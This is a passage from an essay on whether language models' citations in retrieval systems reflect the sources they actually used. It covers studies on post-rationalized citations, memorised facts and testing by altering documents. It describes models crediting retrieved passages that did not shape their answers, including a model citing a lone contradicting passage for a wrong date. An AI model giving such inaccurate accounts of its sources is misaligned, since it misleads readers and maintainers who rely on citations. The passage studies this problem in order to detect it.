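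With retrieved passages, the usual error may instead be citing a passage that the model did not use, because a system's instructions normally tell the model to cite them. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, credited a passage even when it would have given the same answer without it. They then trained the model on examples labelled by removing the information and checking whether the answer changed. This raised its balanced accuracy on retrieved passages from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Training on labels from a causal test can therefore teach a model to report its sources more accurately, but the agents rewarded for correct answers showed no such gain.

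*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2026) offers indirect evidence from nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia extracts with invented ones and asked the same kinds of questions about both versions. All nine models reasoned less well about the invented versions when the answer depended on the replaced details, but their wrong answers were rarely the real-world ones. Memory seems to have helped the models work with familiar text more than it served as a substitute for the text. The study did not test citations, but it is another reason to doubt that every answer comes from either a passage or memory, rather than both.

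### Does it matter to a reader who checks?

Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. I think this is wrong for a reader who opens the passage. A historian who remembers a date and then looks up a reference for it gives readers good evidence. Likewise, a reliable passage that gives Berlin as the capital of Germany confirms the answer whether or not the model needed it.

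Khan and Bhuyan worry that a reader who checks the cartoon passage will be reassured to find the claim's wording there. But the wording is there only because the researchers added it, and even with it the passage would reassure only someone who skimmed. In an ordinary system, the plot summary would not mention Heath Ledger, and anyone who opened it would see that the citation was wrong.

Requiring a model to cite only what changed its answer could make things worse for readers. A model that already knows the capital of Germany would answer "Berlin" without a citation, leaving the reader nothing to check. Wallat and colleagues accept this consequence and think a model that answers from memory should cite itself or give no citation. It would be better to cite the passage but label it as confirmation of the answer rather than its origin.

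Post-rationalization can still mislead a careful reader when the retrieved passages disagree. Suppose four passages give 16 November as the British release date of the first Harry Potter film and a fifth gives 23 November. A model could wrongly produce 23 November from its parameters, then cite the fifth passage. The citation supports the statement, so its recall and precision are perfect, but the reader never sees the four passages that contradict it. A model that based its answer on all five passages would be more likely to give the right date or mention the disagreement.

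The risk is greater for people who can't easily check a citation and so depend on the system having used its sources properly. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where the documents are complex and deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes expertise.

Faithfulness also matters to whoever maintains the system, because answers need to change when the sources do. When Clemson wins another championship and Wikipedia adds it, a system that answers from its passages will update its answer, while one that answers from memory may give the old year and cite the new article. Support checks would catch that error once it occurred, but good scores from before the change would not have revealed the problem. Developers can test for it in advance by altering facts in their own documents, including the titles, and counting how often the answers change to match.
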